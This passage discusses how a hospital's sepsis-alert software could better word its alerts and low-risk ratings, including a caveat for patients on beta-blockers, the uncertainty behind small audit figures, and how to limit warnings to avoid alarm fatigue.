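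A more useful alert would read, "Possible sepsis. About 1 in 3 of these alerts is right at this hospital, including in patients taking beta-blockers. Look for infection and measure lactate now." This shows clinicians how much to trust the alert, keeps them from discounting it because a patient takes beta-blockers, and gives them something to do. The hospital's sepsis specialists would have to choose the action, and the hospital would have to update the figure as its patients or software changed.

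The limitation should appear with low ratings rather than with alerts, because it endangers patients who don't get an alert. The woman in Ibrahim and Hudson's case had a low rating, so a caveat attached to alerts would never have appeared for her. Her rating should have come with a note such as: "Low rating, but this patient takes a beta-blocker, which can hide a fast pulse. The software misses about half of sepsis cases in such patients. If you suspect infection, disregard this rating and measure lactate."

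The hospital needs enough cases to support that figure. If an audit found 40 septic patients on beta-blockers and the software had caught 20, the true sensitivity in this group would probably be between 35% and 65%, clearly below the 75% in other patients. If it had caught four of eight, the range would be about 21% to 79%, and the hospital couldn't be sure the two groups differed. It could still write: "The software may miss sepsis in patients taking beta-blockers. We have too few cases to say how often." The advice to measure lactate if the clinician suspects infection would stay the same.

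Showing this message with every low rating would cause alarm fatigue. Of 1,000 patients on beta-blockers, 914 have no alert, and only 30 of those have sepsis, so there would be 29 or 30 unnecessary warnings for each warning about a patient with sepsis. The hospital could limit the message to patients whose triage notes mention fever or confusion. If the notes mention either sign for 24 of the 30 septic patients and 20% of the other 884, the number of warnings falls from 914 to about 201, and about one in eight would concern a patient with sepsis. The woman in the example was confused, so the message would have appeared for her. The six septic patients with neither sign would still get a falsely reassuring rating with no warning, and protecting them would require software that accounts for beta-blockers.
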